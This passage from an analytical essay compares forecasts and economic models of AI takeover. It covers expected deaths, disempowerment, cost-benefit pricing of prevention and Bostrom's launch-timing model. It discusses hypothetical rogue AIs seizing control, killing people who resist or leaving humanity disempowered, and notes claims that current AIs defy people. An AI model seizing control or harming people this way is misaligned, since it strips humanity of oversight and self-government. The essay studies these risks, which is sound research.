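If the middle group loses half of humanity on average, expected deaths are 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.33, or 33% of humanity. The longtermist loss is harder to calculate because Levin doesn't say how many of the middle cases are permanent. The loss is 0.29 if humanity recovers from all of them and 0.29 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.37 if it recovers from none.

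Levin also expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. That figure follows from the others if the first two groups, which total 37 percentage points, are all takeovers and the other 63 points include none, since 33 ÷ 37 is 0.89. On this reading, Levin thinks a bloodless takeover is very unlikely, whereas Nesov considers it the most likely future.

Levin gives several reasons to expect that an AI takeover would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and an AI strong enough to defeat them would then have a motive to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage from a disaster until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. Levin also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate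 share. The comparison offers some support, but past wars and pandemics have often killed an intermediate share of a population. Finally, Levin argues that today's AIs tend to defy people when the AIs are behaving erratically, so a rogue AI might not calmly work out that sparing humanity would take few resources.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his probability of doom at about 12% and of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction makes up at least three quarters of his probability of doom. A forum user who thought this share far too high gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Their probabilities of extinction are nearly the same, but at w = 0.95 the longtermist loss is about 0.12 for Buterin's forecast and 0.58 for the forum user's.

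Some forecasts cover only deaths. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade. That estimate implies at least 800 million expected deaths and a longtermist loss of at least 0.10. The longtermist loss also rises with the chance that people survive without control, which the estimate doesn't cover.

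### Surveys that ask about both outcomes at once

Surveys collect far more answers than forum threads, and economists who put a price on AI risk often start from them. The latest published results from AI Impacts, the group behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, are from its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. It ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for three versions of a question, randomly assigned to respondents. Each version asked for a single probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

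| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

An answer of 10% implies expected deaths of 9% of the population if nine of the ten percentage points are for extinction and one is for disempowerment without deaths. If the split is reversed, expected deaths are only 1%. The longtermist loss is about 0.10 in both cases, so a longtermist can seemingly use the answer without knowing the split.

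But the word "similarly" is a problem for longtermists too. It means respondents should include disempowerment only if it is about as severe as extinction, so they have to choose something like a loss weight before they answer. Suppose two researchers both expect a 1% chance of extinction and a 39% chance that AIs take control and treat people well. If one considers comfortable disempowerment nearly as bad as extinction and the other considers it mild, the first will answer 40% and the second 1%. Nobody could tell from their answers that they had made the same forecast, and multiplying the 1% answer by a longtermist's w would miss almost the entire loss.

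The same survey also asked all respondents how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The mean probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This figure cannot be used to split the 16.2% into 9 points for extinction and 7 for disempowerment, because extinction is only an example in this question, and respondents had to divide 100% among five levels of outcome instead of judging one event alone.

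Small changes in wording also had large effects. The group asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as the group asked about a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, although the narrower outcome should be no more likely than the broader one. A single figure for the whole panel also depends on whether it is a mean or a median, since the means are about two to three times the medians. Calculating an expected loss requires the mean, which a minority of very worried respondents pulls up.

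Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey for framing its questions around such outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the methods, noting that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks before seeing any mention of extinction, and that the median was still 5% among those who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is decent evidence that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the result on their own. It doesn't help convert the forecast into expected deaths, because even a perfectly representative 5% could mean anything from none to 400 million.

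Later surveys have reused the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend, so the higher figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers think. At 50%, expected deaths could be anywhere from zero to four billion.

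In a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit on existential risk, 59 respondents gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Some of their comments show that they read the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of humans no longer existed. Asking separately about extinction, permanent loss of control and the share of people who die would remove most of this ambiguity.

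*The AI Risk Spectrum* omits the combined wording and reports the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk within 100 years".

### The forecasts side by side

The table uses w = 0.95, with present-generation losses calculated assuming that survivors lose nothing. Forecasts that assume a takeover leave out the chance that none happens, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

| Forecast | Assumes a takeover? | Longtermist loss | Expected share of people who die |
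|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | No | 0.44–0.45 | 0.20 |
| Nesov | No | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Levin | No | 0.29–0.37 | 0.33 |
| Hubinger, next decade | No | At least 0.10 | At least 0.10 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Levin, given takeover | Yes | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Greenblatt, with extinction raised to 90% | Yes | 0.995 | 0.94 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | No | Unknown | Unknown |

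The first three forecasts rank differently on the two counts. Levin's has the highest expected death toll but the lowest longtermist loss. This is because Levin expects takeovers to be deadly but considers them less likely than Nesov does, and gives no separate probability for the nonlethal failures that make up much of Christiano's 46%.

These forecasts are far less precise than the decimals suggest. Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Those swings are much larger than the difference between a w of 0.95 and a w of 1. Only his 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

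Agreement between forecasters is also weak evidence. Christiano and Greenblatt both expect about half of humanity to die in a takeover, but they rely on many of the same arguments about trade and AIs' slight concern for humans, so one wrong argument could skew both estimates. A researcher who replied to Christiano in 2023 with similar numbers thought the resemblance mainly showed how uninformative such estimates are. AI Impacts argues for using them anyway, because every AI policy depends on some guess about the future, and people can at least criticize a guess that is stated.

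The same researcher gave 31% for doom, 36% for things turning out fine, and 33% for futures that fit none of the usual categories. If w is 1, the expected loss could be from 0.31 to 0.64, depending on how much is lost in those uncategorized futures.

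## Cost-benefit models that price the lives at risk

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists have applied the same price to AI, and their best-known models imply that the United States should spend far more on prevention even if future generations are given no weight. These models price only deaths, so they count a takeover that people survive either as no loss or as if it had killed them.

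### The price of a small risk

Economists call the price put on a life at risk the value of a statistical life, or VSL. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The agency warns that this is not the amount anyone would pay to escape certain death.

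Some estimates of the value of a statistical life come from surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, and others from behaviour, such as buying smoke alarms or accepting higher wages for dangerous work. The estimates have risen with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

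Most of the evidence for the value of a statistical life (VSL) concerns very small risks. EPA rules typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 per year, and the VSL may not hold for much larger risks. Multiplying a VSL of $10 million by Christiano's 20% forecast of mass death gives $2 million per person, more than most people could ever pay. The VSL is more reliable for a policy that lowers the risk by a fraction of a percentage point.

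Governments don't always use the price even for ordinary risks. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports the agency's view that the old method implied more certainty than the evidence justified. Critics answered that this values a life at zero dollars. The EPA's objection would apply much more strongly to AI, since there are decades of data on pollution deaths but none on AI takeovers. But the critics' point applies to AI as well, because leaving an uncertain benefit out of an analysis in effect sets it to zero.

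The value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects the difference between living and dying, so it doesn't measure the loss from living without control. One could multiply it by s, each survivor's loss as a fraction of the loss from dying. At s = 0.2 and a VSL of $10 million, the loss would be $2 million per survivor. But economists can't estimate s from wage and smoke-alarm data. They would have to ask people directly, perhaps with a survey experiment like the one in which respondents weighed free elections against income.

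### Shulman and Thornley's 1% risk

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), set out to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the probabilities they rely mainly on Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over the next century. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

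1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. The world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, and each American's risk of dying in one is at least

5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%

Some Americans will die of other causes first, which lowers the average to about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

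However, Ord's 10% for AI is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 multiplied by a 20% chance that such AI leads to an existential catastrophe. His definition includes catastrophes that people survive, so the 10% can overstate the probability of five billion deaths. Shulman and Thornley don't adjust for this overstatement, although they recognize the opposite problem with nuclear war and pandemics. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, because humanity would probably recover, so they use his 5% for the war itself. They also point out that 3% is too low for pandemics, since a pandemic could kill five billion people without permanently destroying humanity's potential.

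If people survive half of the AI catastrophes, the lethal AI risk is 5% and the total for the century is

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 12.5%

That is 1.32% per decade, and each American's risk falls from 1.03% to about 0.73%. If no AI catastrophe killed anyone, the risk from pandemics and nuclear war would still be 0.45%.

This correction may be too large, because five deaths in nine is a minimum. If half of AI catastrophes kill nobody and the other half kill everyone, an AI catastrophe kills half of humanity on average, which is close to five ninths. The personal risk is then about 0.96%, close to the original figure. Greenblatt's guesses are similar, with 51% of people expected to die if there is a takeover. Shulman and Thornley may therefore have reached about the right death toll, even though the probability they used doesn't measure deaths.

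### What the $646 billion rests on

The dollar benefit doesn't use the 1% at all. Shulman and Thornley assume that a package of measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators were told to use:

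$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share of the benefit, $517 billion, still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

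Lowering the personal risk from 1.03% to 0.73% leaves the $646 billion benefit unchanged, because the 0.1-point cut is a separate assumption. That assumption is defended with a thought experiment in which the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds like ours in 2025, but nobody has measured the effect. If one instead assumes that the package removes a fixed share of whatever risk exists, the benefit shrinks with the risk to about $460 billion, only a little more than the cost.

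Whether people would survive an AI takeover makes little difference to the case for the package as a whole, because very little of the money is for AI. The measures that Shulman and Thornley itemise cost about $320 billion, of which some 94% is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their most cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 1 in 65,000. If people would survive half the catastrophes it prevented, it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by twice as much, or about 1 in 33,000. Both reductions are small, and a person who thinks AI takeover is at all likely would probably say that $10 billion, spent well, could achieve them.

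Shulman and Thornley also do the calculation in years of life. At $100,000 for each year in full health, the 0.1-point cut is worth at least $412 billion. The same method can count losses to survivors, though Shulman and Thornley don't use it that way. If life under AI rule were 80% as good as life today, removing a 0.1-point chance of a takeover that kills nobody would be worth about $148 billion to Americans, a little over a third of the $412 billion.

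### Jones's condition for optimal spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

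That figure doesn't say how much to spend, since spending might not remove the risk. In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and AI safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and those who live enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending more makes extinction less likely but leaves less to consume. The best amount is the one at which another dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption. If x is the share of GDP that goes to safety, then

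x ÷ (1 − x) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the probability of extinction, η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of present consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, values Jones regards as low, the right-hand side is 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

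A fuller calculation must let η and δ change as spending rises. In the baseline, the probability of extinction is 1%, half of that risk can be removed, and spending one year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
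|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of life, because the model multiplies one by the other. Jones also ran the model ten million times with random inputs, drawing the extinction risk from between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

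Jones cites the AI Impacts survey to show that experts take the danger seriously, but the survey's question merges extinction with disempowerment. The baseline assumes a 1% risk, far below the survey's medians, so the merged wording weakens Jones's motivation for the model more than the baseline itself. The wording matters more for a variant that draws the risk from between 0% and 10%, where the risk averages 5% and spending averages 20.7% of GDP.

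More seriously, the spending figures don't fit Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that an average person will have left in ten years at about 120 years of consumption today, so that reduction is worth only 0.4 years of consumption. People would be paying about four times what the reduction is worth. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. All ten years of spending count towards reducing the risk, but the cost side of the equation includes only one year of spending. With ten years of costs, the same equations give an optimal spending level of zero in the baseline, and a few percent of GDP if one future generation counts.

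This doesn't refute the simpler argument. If spending $100,000 per person really would remove a 1% risk of death, it would be worth it, and over two decades it would come to about 6% of GDP a year. The zero result also depends on Jones's guess that spending a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk. The first few billion dollars could be far more effective than that, and would have to be for Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion to pass a cost-benefit test. Still, the 15.8% shouldn't be read as what a selfish American ought to pay.

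### Adding survivors to Jones's model

Jones's model has no outcome in which people survive but lose control. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises this line of research, including Jones's work, for taking for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and for ignoring the incentives it might have to help or harm them. If some takeovers would leave people alive, the model needs to include that outcome as a second kind of catastrophe.

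The following extension is an original calculation and does not appear in Jones's paper. Keep the total risk at 1%, but let half of it be extinction and half be survival without control. If only living people count, and survival costs them nothing, the value at stake is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

of what it was, a fall of 50%. This is the same as halving the risk, so by Jones's equations the best share of GDP falls from 15.8% to 8.3%.

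Now count one future generation as Jones does. He assumes that it has as many people as the present one, and that each of their lives is worth twice the remaining life of an American aged about 40, since they have their whole lives ahead of them. If the present generation's remaining lives are worth 1, the future generation's are worth 2, and extinction destroys 3. Suppose that survival without control costs the present generation nothing but destroys 95% of the future generation's value. The value at stake is then

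0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.95 × 2) = 2.45

This is 82% of 3, a fall of about 18%. The best share of GDP falls only from 29.5% to between 27% and 28%. The problem with Jones's units also affects these shares, but it doesn't affect the falls of 50% and 18%, because they concern only the value of what people could lose.

The table extends the calculation to more generations, and to a case where survivors lose a fifth of what they would lose by dying. The loss to future generations stays at 95%.

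| Who counts | Fall if survivors lose nothing | Fall if survivors lose a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 50% | 40% |
| One future generation as well | 18% | 15% |
| Ten future generations as well | 5% | 4% |

Even a little concern for the future moves the estimate most of the way from the present-generation answer to the longtermist one. A government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren might already be in the second row, without valuing galaxies or 10¹⁷ lives.

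However, the 18% in that row depends mostly on the 95%, which is hard to justify for a single generation. The longtermist case for a weight near 1 depends on losing the chance to settle other star systems, but one future generation of ordinary size fits on the Earth. If the AIs let that generation be born and live in comfort, it might lose only 20% of its value. The value at stake would then be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 2) = 1.7, a fall of 43%, which is close to the result for living people alone. The 18% is appropriate for someone who thinks that life without self-government is worth very little, or who expects the AIs to stop people from having children.

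### Is extinction as bad as the sum of its deaths?

Both models assume that the loss from everyone dying equals the loss from one death multiplied by the number of people. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) doubts that governments act as if they believed this, citing evidence about asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

NASA's planetary defence programme tracks dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 it deflected a harmless one as a test. Chevalier puts the programme's cost at $3 billion, a generous estimate, and guesses that it has halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 and saves roughly 4,000 American lives on average. The government has paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones would use for a life ten years from now. Europe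 spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

The estimate is rough, as Chevalier says, and its probabilities have the same problem as Ord's. About 40% of the risk comes from asteroids big enough to destroy a city, which the calculation treats as if they killed every American. The rest comes from larger asteroids that NASA associates with the "possible collapse of civilization", which many people might survive. Leaving out the city-destroying asteroids raises the price per life to about $1.2 million. Allowing for survivors of the larger ones would raise it further, but it would reach $7.5 million only if they killed as few as about one in six Americans.

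Chevalier offers several explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may care a great deal but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries may also hope to benefit from what others spend. This free-riding could be worse for AI, because a country that holds back gives up profits, and its rivals might respond by taking more risks. Low spending on asteroids is therefore weak evidence about how much people value survival, though it is much better evidence that an economist's model recommending 8% of GDP for AI safety won't be enough to make governments spend it.

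For outcomes short of extinction, Chevalier mentions only that AI could cause localised disasters, much as a small asteroid could destroy a city. A permanent loss of control is not localised, and an asteroid strike causes nothing comparable, because its survivors, however few and poor, still govern themselves.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt the sum. Families can partly insure against individual deaths by having children who outlive their parents, but they can't insure against extinction, which kills the children too. This would make extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths. By that logic, a takeover that leaves people free to raise families is much less bad than extinction, even if many die, though the paper's framework compares only individual death with extinction. The "paradox" is that the threat of extinction also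 makes people less patient, so they have less reason to invest in anything with distant benefits, including preventing extinction.

### Doom that includes survivors, with the survivors left out

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) defines doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", and one of its scenarios includes people suffering in a dystopia under AI rule. But its welfare calculations treat every form of doom as extinction, with a value of zero. The paper sets out a four-step decision tree in which AI that can do all human work might arrive, might take over, might be misaligned from the start and, if it isn't, might still go wrong later because people can no longer correct it. If each step has a probability of 50%, the chance of doom is 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19%.

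They ask how large a risk of immediate doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for an economy that grows by 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate and what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would accept at most 0.28%. In this version of the model, extra wealth soon adds almost nothing to people's wellbeing, so becoming vastly richer is only slightly better than today's slow growth and justifies only a very small risk of everyone dying.

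The 0.28% also gives a loss weight, although Growiec and Prettner don't use it for this. Let A be the value of a future in which AI goes well, and N the value of a future with no such AI. If doom is worth zero, the planner is indifferent to a risk p when

(1 − p) × A = N, so p = (A − N) ÷ A

If people survive a takeover and live just as they would have without the AI, they lose A − N compared with the good future, while extinction loses A. Their loss weight w is therefore (A − N) ÷ A, which equals the risk that the planner tolerates. At 0.28%, the loss from surviving without control is tiny compared with the loss from extinction. If half of all misaligned AIs left people in this condition, the planner would tolerate about twice the risk, or 0.56%.

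A modest change in the planner's preferences greatly changes the answer. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, the tolerated risk is 45% and w is 0.45. Surviving without control is then nearly half as bad as dying, purely because the survivors miss out on getting rich. For a similar person, w was 0.97 with Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans, because in that case the AI would have made lives longer. None of these values includes the loss of self-government itself.

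The same assumption about doublings explains why the paper's planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the economy would be growing by 30% a year, so the remaining eighth would reach today's level of consumption in about seven years. If people survived in half of the cases that make up that 10%, and lived as they would have without AI, the planner would give up about 78%. Allowing for survivors doubles the risk that a planner will accept under one set of preferences but barely lowers the share of consumption it will give up under another.

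### Pricing prevention without pricing survival

Some studies avoid putting a value on survival without control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* ranks scenarios by economic damage but excludes human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. Its most severe category therefore contains only scenarios in which everyone dies, and the ranking doesn't show whether a permanent, comfortable loss of control is closer in severity to extinction or to a bad accident.

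*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), by contrast, defines catastrophe as permanent loss of human control and does not count deaths separately. In its model, an AI company divides its computing power among developing stronger models, researching safety and serving customers. A regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long each new level of capability is delayed. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the company goes at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period of rapid progress. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as forecasts.

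Because the regulator minimises a probability, Gan doesn't need to put a price on the catastrophe. People who disagree about w could still agree on how to divide the computing power within a given limit, as long as the division doesn't change how deadly a loss of control would be, but they would not agree on the limit itself. If losing control is nearly as bad as extinction, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points is well worth giving up 11.5% of services. Someone who sets w at 0 and expects nobody to die would see no reason for customers to give up anything.

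## Life-expectancy models of when to launch superintelligence

Counting in years of life instead of dollars makes it easier to compare what AI could add with what it could take away. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom uses this measure to ask whether launching superintelligence would, on average, lengthen the lives of people alive today, and how long they should wait before launching it. He likens the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He sets aside future generations, the main concern of his earlier work, and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds, aliens and trade between superintelligences.

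### Forty years or 1,400

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years, and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom rounds the difference to 40 years and uses it as the average person's remaining life without superintelligence. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, the average person would live roughly another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

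Suppose that launching now kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

At a risk of 97%, the average is 42 years, based on a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of none.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the medicine is. If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be incurable, people live another 60 years instead of 1,400, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If all 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 66.7%.

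### How long to wait

Safety research might make a later launch less dangerous, but people will die during the wait. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, which corresponds to an average remaining life of 40 years. The risk in the model that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it per year. Waiting another year makes the launch about 2 percentage points safer. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and they lose the 80% chance of a very long life that they would have had, which also costs 2 points. Waiting longer would cost more than it gained. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

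p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, compounded continuously. With progress of 10% a year, p is 18.6%. With no progress r is 0, and p is again 97.1%.

The table gives the recommended waits for two starting risks, with and without a 3% annual discount on future years of life.

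| Yearly cut in risk | 20% risk, no discounting | 20% risk, 3% discounting | 50% risk, no discounting | 50% risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

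Without discounting, waits are short when safety progress is very slow, since there is little to wait for, and when it is very fast, since the job is soon done. The longest waits fall in between. Discounting makes the biggest difference when progress is slow. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth less than twice as much as a 40-year one, so the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch drops from 97% to 44%. (One reader who recoded the model found a mistake in Bostrom's undiscounted table. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.)

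Bostrom told readers that he had picked the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily". One reader objected that a million or a billion years would have led to immediate launch in nearly every case, but the formula doesn't support this. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising 1,400 years to a billion shortens the undiscounted wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once life after success is much longer than life before it, the length of the wait depends mainly on the chance of reaching that longer life.

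The wait also shortens if life after success is better than today's, falling from the 11.3 years in the table to 6.7 if it is twice as good. But most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so Bostrom also runs a version in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The wait is then 8.4 years, and the launch still goes ahead with a 21% chance of killing everyone, or about 1.6 billion expected deaths among the eight billion people alive.

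Safety work may not proceed at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If AGI were available today with a risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. With a risk of 80%, it would be 6.3 years.

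Under the same model, reaching AGI sooner can be better. Suppose AGI would normally take five years to develop, with a starting risk of 20% or 50%. If developers could skip those five years, the best plan in one scenario would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a real pause could come too early, move the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause more attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

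### Where the survivors go

In all these calculations, a launch either succeeds or kills everyone. Bostrom mentions misaligned AI that leaves people alive only in the paper's conclusion, where he specifies that "doom" means human extinction. Even certain misalignment might therefore be tolerable in his model. He adds in a footnote that the probability of doom could instead be read as the share of people expected to die. The formula then gives 1,400 years to everyone who isn't killed, including people who live under a misaligned AI.

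Bostrom cites work on whether people would survive, including Greenblatt's notes, but how long survivors would live is a separate question. If a misaligned AI killed 51% of people, as Greenblatt's guesses imply, the other 49% would have to live another 82 years on average to bring average remaining life across the whole population back to 40 years, and for that they would need the AI to share some of its medicine.

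A more cautious assumption is that survivors live out ordinary lives. The following extension is an original calculation and does not appear in Bostrom's paper. It gives each person 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, 40 if humanity survives without control, and none if it goes extinct. Launching raises life expectancy if

1,400 × p(success) + 40 × p(survival without control) > 40

which simplifies to

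p(success) > (1 − p(survival without control)) ÷ 35

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as requiring success to be more than 1/34 as likely as extinction. People who survive without control get what they would have had anyway, so they count neither for nor against the launch.

With a forecast of 20% for extinction, 75% for survival without control and 5% for success, expected life is 0.05 × 1,400 + 0.75 × 40 = 100 years. This is well above 40, so the model favours launching. For a longtermist with a loss weight of 0.95, the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.75, or about 91% of the loss from extinction. This is a strong reason to wait if waiting could raise the 5% chance of success. A longtermist might still launch eventually, since giving up superintelligence for ever might also forfeit most of the future.

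The verdict in favour of launching is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows for the same forecast.

| Assumption | Expected years if launched | Expected years if never launched |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors live 40 years | 100 | 40 |
| Survivors die at once | 70 | 40 |
| Survivors also live 1,400 years | 1,120 | 40 |
| Success gives 60 years, not 1,400 | 33 | 40 |
| Survivors live 40 years, 3% discounting | 15 (discounted) | 18 (discounted) |

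In the second row, launching still gives a longer life expectancy than not launching, even though nobody survives without control, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is enough by itself. Counting people who survive without control changes the answer only when the chance of success is below 1 in 35. Nesov's forecast is an example, with about 2% for a good future, 20% for extinction and nearly all the rest for comfortable disempowerment. Counting these survivors raises the life expectancy from launching from 28 years to 59, which makes launching the better choice even though Nesov expects humanity to lose control in most cases.

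The calculation counts only years of life, so keeping human control adds nothing to the result if people who survive losing it live as long as people in a good future. The third row, for example, gives 1,120 years, the same as a forecast of 80% for success and 20% for extinction.

The last row matters most in practice. With an ordinary discount rate of 3% on future years, launching is worse than not launching, even if life after success is twice as good as life today. Success would have to be about 25% more likely than extinction, instead of 1/34 as likely. For example, a 20% chance of extinction would be acceptable only with at least a 25% chance of success.

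The extension also does not account for lives worse than death. A reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that medicine able to keep people healthy for centuries could also keep them suffering for centuries. If 1,400 years of torment count as minus 1,400 years, moving about four of the 75 percentage points from ordinary survival to torment cancels the 60-year gain.

### Killing most people to give a few long lives

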